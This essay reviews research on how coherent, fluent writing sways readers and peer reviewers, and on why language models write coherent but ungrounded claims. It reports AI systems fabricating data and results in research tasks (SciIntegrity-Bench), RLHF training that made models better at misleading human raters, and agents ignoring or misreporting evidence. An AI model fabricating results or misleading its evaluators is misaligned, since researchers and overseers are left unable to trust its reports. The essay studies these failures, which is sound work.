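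A story can also seem complete because nobody has told the other side. Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, gave people the background facts of legal disputes, showed some of them one party's arguments and others both parties' arguments, and asked them to predict how jurors would vote. The people who read one side leaned towards it, although they knew that the other side had a case and could have worked out much of it from the facts. They were also more confident and less accurate than the people who read both sides. A scientific paper is one-sided in the same way, because its authors decide which results and objections to include.

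According to Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's *story model*, jurors arrange the evidence from a trial into a story and choose the verdict that matches it. Their confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, and whether another story would work as well. In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie gave mock jurors the evidence from a murder trial. They presented each side's evidence either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order of the testimony in court (witness order). The share of guilty verdicts differed between versions, even though the content was the same.

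| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

In one experiment, a defendant was two and a half times as likely to be convicted when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order as when only the defence's was. However, evidence in story order is also easier to read, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coherence from that of ease of reading.

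### How ease and coherence reinforce each other

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent and valid argument is easier to understand than an incoherent one, and may deserve more belief for that reason. But people notice a feeling of ease more readily than its source, so they may attribute the ease to the argument itself when it came from repetition or a familiar phrase.

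In 2017, Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed a closer link between coherence and ease of reading. In their *referential theory*, as summarised by Calio and colleagues, people judge a statement by how many relevant items it calls up from memory and how coherently those items are linked. Reading that the Red Baron was a German fighter pilot in the First World War activates or creates memories of the man and the war, and connects them. When readers see the statement again, the added links make their memories more coherent, so they read it more easily and are more likely to believe it.

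This suggests that a paper can make its main finding more believable simply by restating it, even though the restatements add almost no evidence. Paraphrasing clearly does not remove the effect. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 when the repetition kept only the gist of a statement and 0.36 when it was word for word, though the difference was not statistically significant and only 16 estimates involved gist.

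The theory also suggests a risk for specialists. A text in their field calls up more memories for them, so an invented result in the field's usual vocabulary could seem especially natural to them. But they also know more facts that might conflict with it. Experiments on scientific explanations give some idea of when that knowledge helps.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations

For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. The bad ones only restated the finding. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view, and the bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned that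 brain scans showed activity in a relevant region, which added nothing to the logic.

The researchers asked 81 people with no training in neuroscience to rate the explanations from −3 to +3. Bad explanations averaged −0.73 without the brain scans and 0.16 with them, so the irrelevant detail moved the average from unsatisfying to mildly satisfying. It barely raised the ratings of good explanations. Students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience responded much like the novices, but 48 experts gave no extra credit to bad explanations that mentioned the brain, and rated good ones lower when the neuroscience was irrelevant.

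Later work has mostly confirmed the effect on lay readers. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) reproduced it in several experiments and found that adding a picture of a brain made no further difference. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments and found a mild effect overall. It was stronger for text than for brain images, and stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2016) showed that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when these included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding.

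In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people, recruited online, to judge the quality of two studies from their abstracts, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. All had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. He added a sentence to one abstract containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in its new setting. Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but he did not find this tendency among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

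In both studies, the people who resisted the added material were those who knew what it should have contributed. A neuroscientist can see when mentioning a brain region explains nothing, and a physicist can see when an equation has undefined symbols. Such knowledge helps people detect a bad explanation or a faulty step, but it helps much less with invented data.

### Explanations written by language models

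*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. The 301 participants saw answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers also extracted the model's own probability for each answer, which they did not show to participants.

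They then measured how well each set of probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People who read the model's ordinary explanations gave the right answer a higher probability only 59% to 60% of the time. On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

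In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate on random pairs was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

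People did respond to words of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the stated certainty matched the model's own probability, people's confidence followed accuracy more closely. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, since most of them didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. The models in this study are long out of date, but the length effect comes from how readers respond, so better models won't necessarily remove it.

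Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied decisions rather than confidence. In their study, 320 people read short profiles and predicted a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but more persuasive wording did not increase this further. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong.

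Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations raise confidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in confidence between people who saw explanations of an AI's advice and people who saw none. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without explanations, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two different kinds. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers were about a quarter more confident and about a quarter more accurate when they had a model's explanations. Explanations can help when they contain information that the reader lacks and can use, but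 they may also raise readers' confidence when they contain no such information.

Wording also affects how credible a scientific text seems, apart from any explanation it contains. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested what happens when AI systems pass a text along a chain, each rewriting the last one's version. It compared readers' ratings of original scientific passages with their ratings of the versions after about a hundred such steps. Readers found the later versions more credible, whether the original was cautious or assertive, even though the evidence behind the passages had not changed. The effect on what readers intended to do was weaker.

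Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to a coherent but ungrounded paper. They showed 81 people true summaries and fluent fabrications. Without more information, people rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the display showed how much verified evidence supported each text, people rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher. But the researchers had set these indicators themselves, so the indicators were always right. The automatic version, which searched the web for evidence and compared several answers from the same model, was only slightly better than chance at detecting false answers.

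Few of these experiments used scientists as subjects. Steyvers and Marusich recruited members of the public through an online panel and asked them about trivia, exam questions, incomes and school results. The experts in Weisberg's study and the postgraduates in Eriksson's are closer to the readers of scientific papers, but they judged short explanations and abstracts, not whole papers.

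## Why do language models write coherently whether or not the claim is grounded?

A language model can produce a consistent account about as easily without an experiment as with one. This is because of how developers train models and how research systems use them.

### Learning to predict text

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a developer adjusts a model until it assigns high probability to the text in a huge collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to false statements even if every document in the collection is true. Their proof links writing to an easier task, which is to sort an even mixture of valid statements and errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely writes errors must therefore be good at sorting them, and the proof turns this into a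 rough bound:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

The bound is close to exact when possible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

A language model trained on enough text seldom misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so the model can't work out one that wasn't in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked a DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format.

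A language model can learn coherence, like spelling, from regular patterns in its training text. That text contains many abstracts that match their results and conclusions that follow from their tables, and the model can apply these patterns to any subject. But patterns in other papers don't determine whether a particular drug lowered blood pressure by four points or nine in a particular trial, just as they don't determine a person's birthday. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to write a coherent results section without giving it the information needed to report the results correctly.

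As *Innovation* (2026) explains, an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a "fact" without reference to truth, as any statement that the source of the training documents might contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia. This is a strange definition for science, since it counts every new discovery as a hallucination and every error in the training text as a fact, but it fairly describes what pretraining rewards.

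### Learning to satisfy raters

Developers then train the model further and measure its progress with tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly will average 0.1 points if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty, because otherwise developers who aim for high scores will keep producing models that state guesses as fact.

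When a task has no answer key, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the original model to get high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote short programs and was rewarded automatically based on whether they passed the two simplest tests. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

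| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after the training. Before it, the model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed that the argument was unreliable. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, so coherence became a weaker sign that an answer was right.

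However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories. The model in training received only the opening of each one, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues gave a newer model the full stories, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the shortened stories, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The researchers reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human part of the study.

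So the rise of 24 percentage points on story questions is a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. The corrected experiment is more informative. Training improved accuracy when the grader could compare an answer with the story, but barely improved it when the grader could not. A grader who sees a manuscript without the data is in much the same position as a reward model without the story. Automated graders don't solve this problem, since *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording can raise the scores AI judges give to mathematical solutions.

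### Finishing the paper

An AI research system has to produce a paper, and its writing stage can do so even if the experiment failed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI. Five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

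For *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) wrote 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly, for example because a data file was empty or a required tool was unavailable. The only correct response was to report the problem. They gave each task to seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, using simple software that let the model run code, read files and write a report. Human annotators judged 36 of the 231 runs to be outright misconduct and another 43 to be flawed, a total of 34.2%.

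In the three tasks with missing data, all seven models generated synthetic data, though some disclosed this. One file contained nine column headings and no rows, but Claude reported loading 2,400 rows of readings from industrial machines. It gave an average vibration of 3.50 mm/s and a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that did not exist in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. Nothing in the report would look wrong to a reader who did not open the file. Claude had the fewest cases of misconduct of the seven models, with one in 33 tasks, and Kimi had the most, with twelve.

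Another task gave the models measurements of flame speed at different pressures. The speed should have fallen steadily as pressure rose, but the data contained a sudden jump. Kimi's output described the jump, split the data there and fitted a curve almost perfectly to the clean part. It then presented the jump as evidence of two combustion regimes and offered four physical explanations, but did not mention the possibility of measurement error. The explanations made the account more coherent but added no evidence, as with the penguin that Rick suggested without having seen Tweety.

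These tasks were designed to trap the models, so the 34.2% is not an estimate of how often AI systems misreport ordinary research. The models did well on some of the tasks. None tuned its method on the test data or reported only the favourable performance measures, perhaps because warnings against both are common in the training text. Undisclosed fabrication also depended on the instructions, falling from 20.6% to 3.2% when Yang and colleagues removed the explicit pressure to finish the task. The models generated synthetic data just as often, but were much more likely to disclose it. OpenAI applied the same kind of pressure in the First Proof test when it instructed ChatGPT not to return without a complete proof.

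### When results don't change the conclusion

A conclusion can also be ungrounded when the experiment worked. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a YouTuber who asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. It predicted that the free end would drop. He let go on live video and the pen stayed level, but ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

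The same article reports on a much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. They used Claude to label the steps in a sample of the transcripts with categories such as hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent collected a result and went on without using it. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and in only 26% did it revise a belief because evidence had refuted it.

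The last figure is hard to interpret, because an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise. The unused results are harder to excuse, and they were common even in tasks where the agent had to work out a hidden structure (60%). On the harder tasks, showing agents the first steps of a successful run did not help, and they improved only when given nearly the whole solution. All three models are now well behind the best available.

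Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether AI agents' answers depended on the data. They took 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells and made altered copies of the data for each. One copy lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and another reversed it, for instance by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell. They counted an answer as grounded only if it was right on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Agents using Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, but scored 41% by the stricter standard.

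In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and then asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent wrote that PECAM1 was missing, but still gave it as the answer because it was "the only option left". The answer is correct, but nothing in the data supported it.

What the models had learned about the genes in training seems to have outweighed the data. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so most of these failures weren't due to the models not knowing how to analyse the data. A biologist might also trust a textbook over one odd dataset, and might be right to. But a paper that presented the textbook answer as a finding from the dataset would misrepresent the evidence for it.

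Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't reliably show whether the data affected the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares reading it to being a fitness trainer on the phone who hears grunts but can't tell whether the client is exercising. According to Science News, he and others have found that models can reason correctly and then give a wrong answer, or the reverse, and that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still answer correctly. Stated reasoning can also conflict with an agent's own results. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes an agent in a particle identification experiment that used evidence to reject a false hint, then defended its chosen measure with three claims that its own tables refuted.

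Zhang and Li also prove that no one can tell from the transcript of a single run whether the agent's answer depended on the data. For any transcript and answer, there could be two agents that both produce them from the original data, only one of which would have answered differently if the data had been different. A human or AI reader would see the same text in both cases, so the only way to tell the agents apart is to change the data and run them again.

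### Arguing both sides

In *The sophist in the server*, an essay in EMBO Reports, Colangelo and Galli (2026) describe asking a language model to explain a biological puzzle from their own work. The model gave a fluent account of the mechanism. When they asked for the opposite argument, it gave that just as readily and confidently.

One of their examples is a cytokine, an immune signalling protein, that is supposed to speed up wound healing. A model might argue that the cytokine draws immune cells into the wound, where they clear away dead tissue and release growth factors, so new skin forms sooner. Asked to argue the opposite, it might say that these immune cells release enzymes that damage new tissue and prolong the inflammation, so healing takes longer. Both arguments start with the cytokine drawing in immune cells, and each step explains the next. But for a given dose and type of wound,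 they can't both be right about the outcome.

If the model can write an equally good argument whichever effect the cytokine has, the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading one of these arguments should not change a researcher's mind. To learn which effect it has, they would have to compare how fast wounds close with and without the cytokine, or find a source that reports this comparison.

A reader can test any argument from a model by asking it to argue for the opposite conclusion. If the second argument is just as good, the first one's coherence was not evidence for its conclusion. If the second has to contradict well-known facts, the comparison is informative, but only to a reader who knows those facts. The test doesn't discredit any real measurements that either argument cites.

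Colangelo and Galli report an experience and offer an analysis, but they don't measure how often this happens. Other studies suggest that models argue well enough for their point to matter. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a model won 51.2% of its formal debates against human experts. Raters generally scored it higher than people on clarity and confidence, and equal on evidence and originality. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show that models can also persuade people of very poorly supported claims.

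### Asking again

Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree can expose some errors, but not all. It would have exposed the invented birthdays, which differed each time. But answers from one model are not independent, and some errors recur every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked four models trivia and science questions and drew 15 extra answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. They tested a standard method that treats differences in meaning among the answers as a sign of error. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the method picked out the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when the model's errors varied, but 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is no better than guessing. This is almost inevitable, since the method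 measures disagreement and self-consistent errors produce none. Larger models made fewer varying errors but at least as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors is the kind that repeated sampling misses.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected GPT-4.1's answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions in sets of 50. In 77% of the sets, at least four-fifths of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those sets the agreed answer was wrong. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall, so strong agreement raised the chance of a right answer only from 48% to 52%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. In a smaller, 48-question test, the ratio was about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 but more than 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so agreement is stronger evidence for some models than for others. A few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys.

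Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the value of checking a claim with a second model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

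Tan and colleagues give a more hopeful figure. Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating an error on some questions, and a larger model from another company repeated the same error on only 9.6% of them. The results are compatible because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included those that the second model got right. The questions Tan and colleagues used also had no fixed list of options, which leaves more ways to be wrong.

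A second model's disagreement is a useful warning, but the value of its agreement depends on how often it shares the first model's errors. Suppose it confirms 80% of the first model's right answers. If it also repeats 10% of the wrong ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 8, but if it repeats half of them, by only 1.6. Rates measured on questions with known answers may not hold for a claim that is new to science.

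## What do peer reviewers miss, and does good writing sway them?

Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how well peer reviewers check papers, mainly through *planted-error studies*. In these studies, researchers insert known faults into a manuscript and count how many each reviewer reports. Reviewers can find the faults from the manuscript alone, without seeing the data, the code or the laboratory.

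### Planted errors

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) was about to publish and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Richard Smith, the BMJ's editor, reported in *Peer review* (1997) that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. The trial mainly tested whether it helps to hide the authors' names from reviewers or to make reviewers sign their reports. Neither changed how many weaknesses they found.

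*Who reviews the reviewers?* (William Baxt and colleagues, 1998) tested 203 reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine with a manuscript about a fictitious trial, in which the drug propranolol appeared to relieve migraine. The manuscript contained ten major errors. The reviewers missed about two-thirds of them, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A reader could find that inconsistency by comparing two parts of the paper, so a paper that has passed peer review may not even be coherent.

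The largest of these studies, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), also tested whether training helps. It used three published reports of randomised trials, each with nine major and five minor errors added. About 600 BMJ reviewers, who knew they were in a study, received the papers one at a time over several months. Before any training, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, according to *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). They most often caught biased randomisation, a way of assigning people to groups that makes the comparison unfair. Among reviewers who stayed in the study, 30% did not recommend rejecting the first paper, compared with 42% of those who dropped out after it.

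Journals usually combine the reports of two or three reviewers. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding each major error, independently of the others, two reviewers would find about half of the errors between them and three would find about 64%. The true figures are probably lower, because some errors are harder to see than others and reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was an unwitting subject in one of the BMJ's studies and disputes what it showed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she says she told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the journal never took up the offer. She is sure that many other reviewers also stopped early. If so, the few flaws they reported don't show that they would have missed the rest. Smith replied that Greenhalgh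 had no evidence for this, though Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

However, this explanation only applies to reviewers who wanted to reject the paper. The others had no such reason to stop, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation in any of the three papers, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection. Baxt's results were similar. Reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors, while those who recommended rejection found 39%. The averages therefore understate what some reviewers noticed, but the reviewers who would have let the paper through did miss most of its faults.

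### Training and checklists

Training had a small effect that did not last. On the second paper, reviewers who had used a self-taught package found on average 3.14 of the nine major errors and those who had attended a one-day workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. By the third paper, about six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. But the trials' results were inconsistent, so a modest benefit remains possible.

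A list of specific questions seems to help more. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared journals' usual reviews of 120 randomised trials with reviews by early-career researchers who used an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard list of what reports of randomised trials should contain. The early-career researchers flagged 84% of the inadequately reported items and wrongly flagged 37% of the well-reported ones. The usual reviews flagged 19% and 20%, respectively, so a complaint in them was no sign that an item was poorly reported (likelihood ratio about 0.9).

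The comparison is a little unfair to the journals' reviewers, because the tool's users had to consider every item, while ordinary reviewers comment on whatever they choose. The comparison also concerns missing information, which is easier to define than a faulty design. Still, the result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that repetition has little effect on people who have to judge each statement when they first read it. People seem to notice more when they have to answer a question about each part of a text than when they form a general impression.

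A paper's results can also affect how closely reviewers examine its methods. In 2010, Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers one of two versions of an invented trial. The methods sections were identical, but in one version the treatment worked better than the alternative, and in the other there was no difference. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 planted errors in the version with no difference and 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the methods higher in the positive version, at 8.24 against 7.53. Reviewers may have been less critical of the positive version because it made a more satisfying story, or because they thought its result more worth publishing.

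### Why hoaxes show less than trials

Hoaxes are much better known than these experiments. In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately absurd essay on quantum gravity in Social Text, a journal of cultural studies. The hoax tested the judgement of the journal's editors, who did not send the essay to outside referees. In 2005, three MIT students wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles grammatical but meaningless computer science papers, and got one accepted at a conference. Publishers later withdrew more than a hundred SCIgen papers. Any specialist who read these papers attentively would have seen that they were meaningless, so they tested whether anyone had read them.

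The journalist John Bohannon ran a more systematic test for the magazine Science in 2013. He sent versions of a fake, seriously flawed paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. By the time his article appeared, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. According to the BMJ's report (2013), most of the journals decided without any peer review. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognised the flaws, and 16 of those were accepted anyway. Quartz's *A shocking number of academic journals have accepted studies* adds that the little feedback Bohannon received was mostly about formatting.

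Many readers took this as proof that open-access journals have low standards. But Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist quoted in CJR, objected that Bohannon had sent nothing to traditional subscription journals, which might have done just as badly. Bohannon acknowledged to Retraction Watch that the lack of a control group was a limitation (*Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers*, 2013). His article, *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, describes the review at PLOS ONE as among the most rigorous, though critics had accused that open-access journal of poor quality control.

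Bohannon also did not submit a sound paper for comparison. Journals that reached a decision accepted the fake paper 62% of the time. If they accept sound papers at the same rate, acceptance is no evidence that a paper is sound. If they accept 95% of sound papers, acceptance is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

Most planted-error studies also have this gap, since every reviewer receives a faulty paper. The researchers can still measure the effect of training reviewers or hiding the authors' names, because they assign reviewers to groups at random. Emerson's experiment went further by randomising the paper's results, and the same approach works for a paper's prose.

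### The same research in better prose

For *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent a total of about six hours on each paper to make it easier to read. They worked mainly on the title, abstract and introduction, and left the technical content alone. Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five edited and five unedited, and nobody saw both versions of a paper. The economists did not know about the editing, although six guessed at the end that the study was about writing.

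The table shows the average effect of editing on the economists' judgements, for all papers and then separately for those that were originally badly written and those that were originally well written.

| Judgement | All papers | Badly written originals | Well-written originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, in standard deviations | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.12 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference, in percentage points | +8.4 | +11.1 | +5.8 |
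| Chance of publication in a good journal, in percentage points | +4.1 | +5.1 | +3.0 |
| Chance of rejecting it without review, in percentage points | −5.1 | −6.0 | −4.2 |

The first three effects are statistically significant for all papers together. None of the effects for well-written papers is significant, but the gap between badly and well-written papers could be due to chance.

Eighteen writing experts rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations better written. The economists rated the writing only 0.20 standard deviations better, but they raised their rating of the paper as a whole by the same amount. One would expect this if they found the edited versions easier to read and credited some of that ease to the research, as people do in the experiments on fluency.

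Being swayed by good writing is not entirely a mistake. Feld and colleagues argue that clear writing is part of a paper's quality, and a better introduction can help an economist see a real contribution. But the editing added no new evidence that a paper's results were true. The experiment also did not vary how sound the research was, so it doesn't show whether polish helps unsound papers as much as sound ones.

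The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, whereas the reviewers in Schroter's trial spent nearly two hours. The findings therefore apply best to conference selection and to an editor's first look at a submission. Longer reading might reduce or remove the effect of editing. The only earlier experiment of this kind, by J. Scott Armstrong in 1980, had the opposite result. Experts thought less of four management papers when he made their conclusions easier to read. Armstrong's experiment was much smaller, though, and he edited the papers himself.

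### When complex prose stopped being a good sign

Language models have made good prose easy to produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how this has changed the value of good prose as a signal of quality. They analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify papers written with a model's help, they compared the words in each abstract with those typical of people and of GPT-3.5. They measured the complexity of the writing mainly by combining sentence length with syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked which papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

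Papers with more complex prose were more likely to get published if they were written without a language model, but less likely if they were written with one, even though papers written with a model had more complex prose on average. The same reversal appeared with other measures of complexity and with promotional language. It also appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

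Feld's editors improved papers by making the prose simpler while the research stayed the same. Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that complex prose was once a good sign, compared different papers by different people. Experienced authors may have written more complex sentences and also done better research, without the sentences themselves impressing anyone.

Both measures of quality depend on reviewers, so the reversal could have arisen partly because reviewers disliked papers that sounded machine-written. Kusumegi and colleagues also say that they can't establish cause and effect, and that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit a model's text. The models of 2023 and early 2024 were much weaker than today's.

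Even so, the change hurts reviewers who treat elaborate prose as a sign of care. In an invented example, 60% of the good papers written without a model and 40% of the weak ones have such prose, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Among papers written with a model, the shares are 70% and 80%. If authors use a model for half of the good papers and half of the weak ones, and reviewers can't tell which, the overall shares are 65% and 60%, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. If they use one for half of the good papers but three-quarters of the weak ones, the shares are 65% and 70%. Elaborate prose is then more common in weak papers, and treating it as a sign of care does more harm than good.

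Reviewers can't solve this by distrusting complex prose instead, because an author can ask a model for short sentences and plain words. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions. Godlee's trial gives little reason to think this would help, since reviewers who knew who wrote the paper found no more of its weaknesses than those who didn't. The number of papers is also growing. Researchers who began using language models then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar researchers who did not, depending on the preprint archive.

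### A story the research never followed

In 1963, the immunologist Peter Medawar argued on BBC radio that the scientific paper is a fraud. *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?* (Tregoning, 2026) explains that he meant the standard format gives a false account of how scientists work, not that they invent results. A paper states a problem, describes the methods, reports the results and draws a conclusion, as though the researcher had just recorded facts until the answer emerged. Real research is messier and more creative. Tregoning thinks the complaint matters more now because the format hides the human part of the process.

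Medawar's point also affects how much a reviewer can learn from a paper's coherence. Suppose a researcher tests three explanations and only the third fits the data. The introduction may then present the third as the natural idea to test, and the results will seem to confirm a prediction that nobody made. The experiment and measurements are real, but some of the paper's coherence comes from how the researcher told the story afterwards. A language model trained on many such papers can learn to tell the same kind of story. The failed attempts might have helped a reviewer judge whether anyone did the work, but the format leaves them out.

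### What journals ask reviewers to do

Many scientists would say that the planted-error studies test reviewers on the wrong task. Greenhalgh complains that the BMJ treated review as a technical matter of "spotting errors" rather than a scholarly one of interpretation and judgement. On this view, reviewers decide whether a paper is important and plausible, and nobody should expect them to detect fraud.

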